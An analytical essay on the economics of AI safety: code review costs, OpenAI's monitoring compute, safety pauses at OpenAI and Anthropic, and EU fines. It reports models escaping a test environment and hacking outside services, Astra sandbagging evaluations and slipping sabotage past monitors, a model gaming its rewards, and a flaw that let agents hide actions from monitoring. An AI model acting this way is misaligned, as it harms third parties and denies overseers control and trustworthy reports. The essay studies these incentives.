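For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handles 310. About 99 of these get no human review, up from 11. About 65 get a review with written comments, up from 39, and growth in the number of reviewers would explain most of that increase. Reviewers kept reading carefully at roughly their old pace, and most of the extra pull requests went to machines or to people who approved them without comment.

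In the models, each check has a fixed cost, ε, and users can check as often as they like. At this company attention was scarce, so each careful review took time from another. The effective cost of a check therefore rose with the amount of code, even if reading one change took no longer than before.

Review may also have taken a little longer. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, and drew 9% more comments. The 20% is elapsed time, which includes hours when nobody was reading. The number of review rounds did not change, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. None of these figures measures the minutes a reviewer spends, which we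 would need to estimate ε.

Checking less did not obviously harm the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to precede a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. Reviewers might check less because a long run of good code has earned their trust, or because they are overloaded, regardless of the code's quality. A count of reviews cannot distinguish these reasons.

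*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. This pattern is harder to explain as careful trust, because someone who trusted carefully would start by checking newcomers.

Automated review makes checks cheaper, but its accuracy limits how much it helps. A reviewer that is right 70% of the time is worth at most 40% as much as a perfect one, according to the formula for the press.

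### A fifth of the computing power

AI developers also check their own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, which is the computing power used to run a model. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after its models escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

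Simple classifiers inspect all the text the model generates and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. When an alert is among the most serious, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

The classifiers are a standing cost, while the investigators are closer to a contingent one, since they start work only when something looks wrong. Suppose that classifiers add 5% to the compute bill and that a full investigation costs as much as the work it examines. Investigating everything would then add 105%, but investigating the most suspicious 15% would add only 20%. (This split is invented, and only the total matches OpenAI's estimate.)

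The developer pays for this monitoring, so in the models it belongs to the safety cost c. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the new safety checks can also burden users by slowing, pausing or stopping legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI monitors all use of its model GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and does not cut back to occasional checks after a period of good behaviour. This makes sense if a single undetected attack could cost far more than years of monitoring. But checking every run still depends on the accuracy of each check, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately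 do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

Each check then provides less protection for the same cost. If accuracy (q) fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the value of a check would drop by 22%, because it is proportional to 2q − 1.

OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. It may have misbehaved less or hidden it better. Tests of what the model does are more informative. OpenAI reports that in tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. This supports OpenAI's claim, provided Astra did not recognise that it was being tested.

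The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

### Engineers and weeks

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up development time for safety in 2026. The rows for Anthropic come from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The figure for OpenAI's second pause comes from ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

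| Company | When | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February | Three days of training on one model, which it discarded after the model learned to game its rewards |
| Anthropic | April | About a month of changes to its training environments |
| Anthropic | April to early summer | Product work by about 150 engineers, and most new features |
| Anthropic | Summer | Several weeks of higher-risk training |
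| OpenAI | Summer | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for release |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run |
| OpenAI | September | 11 days of reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models |

If the 150 engineers spent three months on security, reliability and privacy, they did about 38 years of work. At an assumed €500,000 per engineer per year, that work cost about €19 million. Not building features during those months may have cost more.

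Vetting training environments posed the same problem as code review, because Anthropic was producing them faster than it could check them. A person had to judge each environment that the automated system flagged, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

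Even a short delay can matter in a winner-takes-all race. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days. If they had stopped all its progress, a rival that never paused would have been about 7% faster over the year, or s = 1.07 in the two-developer race described earlier. Both developers would then do better by being safe whenever the disaster risk was above 7%, but imitation would favour safety only above 69%.

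OpenAI continued other work during the pauses, so 7% is too high, but a smaller figure hardly changes the second threshold. Even a delay of one day a year would leave it at 67%, because in that model any lead wins the whole prize. So whether a company can accept a pause depends much less on the pause's length than on how much the company loses by coming second.

Both companies did pause, which suggests that a company doesn't lose everything by coming second. Some safety work also protects the company that does it. Anthropic began moving engineers in April, before its summer incidents, partly because it thought its new model would attract well-resourced attackers. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that how long and how strong such efforts are depends partly on market pressure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports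 that in February Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. In August Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, which would spare a cautious company the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

### What a 3% fine is worth

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market.

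If an unsafe developer has a 10% chance of paying the full 3%, its expected penalty is 0.3% of turnover. The penalty deters it only if safety costs less than that, since v has to exceed c. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 0.3% is €30 million. That would cover the assumed €19 million for Anthropic's engineers, but monitoring could easily cost more. If monitoring costs 20% of the compute it covers, a developer that spends more than 1.5% of its turnover on that compute would save money by dropping the monitoring and risking the fine:

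| Chance of the full fine | Expected penalty (share of turnover) | At €10 billion turnover | Dropping monitoring pays if the compute it covers costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% | €15 million | 0.75% of turnover |
| 10% | 0.3% | €30 million | 1.5% |
| 15% | 0.45% | €45 million | 2.25% |
| 50% | 1.5% | €150 million | 7.5% |

These figures overstate the deterrent effect of a fine, because they assume the maximum and compare one fine with one year of safety spending. If a case covers three years of violations, the developer has saved c three times, so an expected penalty of 0.3% amounts to only 0.1% per year. However, exclusion from the market could cost a developer more than a fine. If it makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, even a 2% chance of losing them for a year is an expected loss of sales equal to 0.4% of turnover.

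The AI Act's record is too short to tell how likely a fine is. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information.

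The Digital Services Act, an older EU law for online platforms, is a rough comparison. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* counts 20 preliminary findings of a violation since supervision began in April 2023, and fines of €120 million to €550 million against three companies. If each of those companies accounts for one finding, about 15% of the findings have led to a fine. That share could rise as open cases end, but it leaves out violations that the Commission never found. A 10% chance of a fine is therefore not obviously too pessimistic.

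A case can also change a company's behaviour without a fine. For example, the Commission dropped one against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, made concessions. But if the worst outcome is usually a promise to comply, a company loses little by waiting to comply until the Commission asks.

Raising the maximum fine would help only if the chance of being fined did not fall in response, and it does fall when inspectors follow their own interest.

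In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, a team to test them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. By itself, the accord raises v only through the embarrassment of breaking a public promise.

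The accord also doesn't specify what the auditors must test. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Companies that choose their own auditors may prefer lenient ones, as in the market for private regulators. Audits under Illinois SB 315 don't start until 2028.

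### Who finds out?

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents themselves. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

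Self-reporting can give a developer a reason not to monitor its models. Suppose one developer monitors its models, finds and reports every incident, and then faces a 10% chance of the full fine. Its expected penalty is 0.3% of turnover. A second developer doesn't monitor, and the press exposes its incidents one time in five. If exposure also brings a 10% chance of the full fine, the second developer's expected penalty is 0.06% of turnover, and it saves the cost of monitoring.

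A regulator can correct this by fining developers for failing to monitor or report, and by being more lenient with those who come forward. Virkkunen told reporters that the Act already requires developers to monitor their models after release and to have outside experts test very capable ones. Enforcing these duties may be easier than finding incidents, because a regulator can see that a monitoring system is missing even in a year when nothing goes wrong. A missing contribution to a punishment fund is also visible when there is nothing to punish.

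### When someone else gets hurt

In the user–developer models, an unsafe product harms the user who adopts it, but the incidents of 2026 mostly hurt people who had not adopted the product involved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.

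A customer who uses the same company's chatbot to write letters loses nothing from such an attack. The product is unsafe but still useful to her. In this case, users adopt the product without checking it, and only a large enough penalty makes developers build safely. Cheaper checks and better journalism then have no effect, unless some users are willing to give up a useful product to protect strangers.

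The attacks in July also happened during testing, and users can't refuse a product that isn't yet on sale. The law may be weaker during testing too. Bloomberg reports that the AI Act contains exemptions for research, although its sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks.

That leaves only the fine to make developers take victims' losses into account, and it is small for that purpose. Suppose unsafe development costs outsiders €200 million and safety would cost the developer €100 million. Society gains €100 million if the developer is safe. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the full fine is €300 million. If the chance of receiving it is 10%, the developer expects to lose €30 million, so it saves €70 million by being unsafe. The chance of a fine would have to exceed one in three for safety to be less expensive.

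Apps that produce fake nude images of real people are a clearer case, because the user is paying for the harm to others. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that an EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover. A developer that sells nothing else would have to give up its entire business to comply. If its sales were €1 million, it could not pay a €35 million fine, so the most it could lose is what it owns.

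The Commission therefore also approached companies that such developers depend on. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep these apps from spreading. Checking four large intermediaries takes less work than finding every small developer. An app removed from the stores also loses most of its customers without a court case.

Individuals can also complain to the authorities or go to court. This moves the checking from users, who have no reason to do it, to the people harmed, who have a strong reason. Complaints and lawsuits work best when victims know what happened to them. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself online knows that someone made it, though she may not know which app they used. By contrast, an organisation may not notice that an AI agent has entered its systems until the developer tells it.
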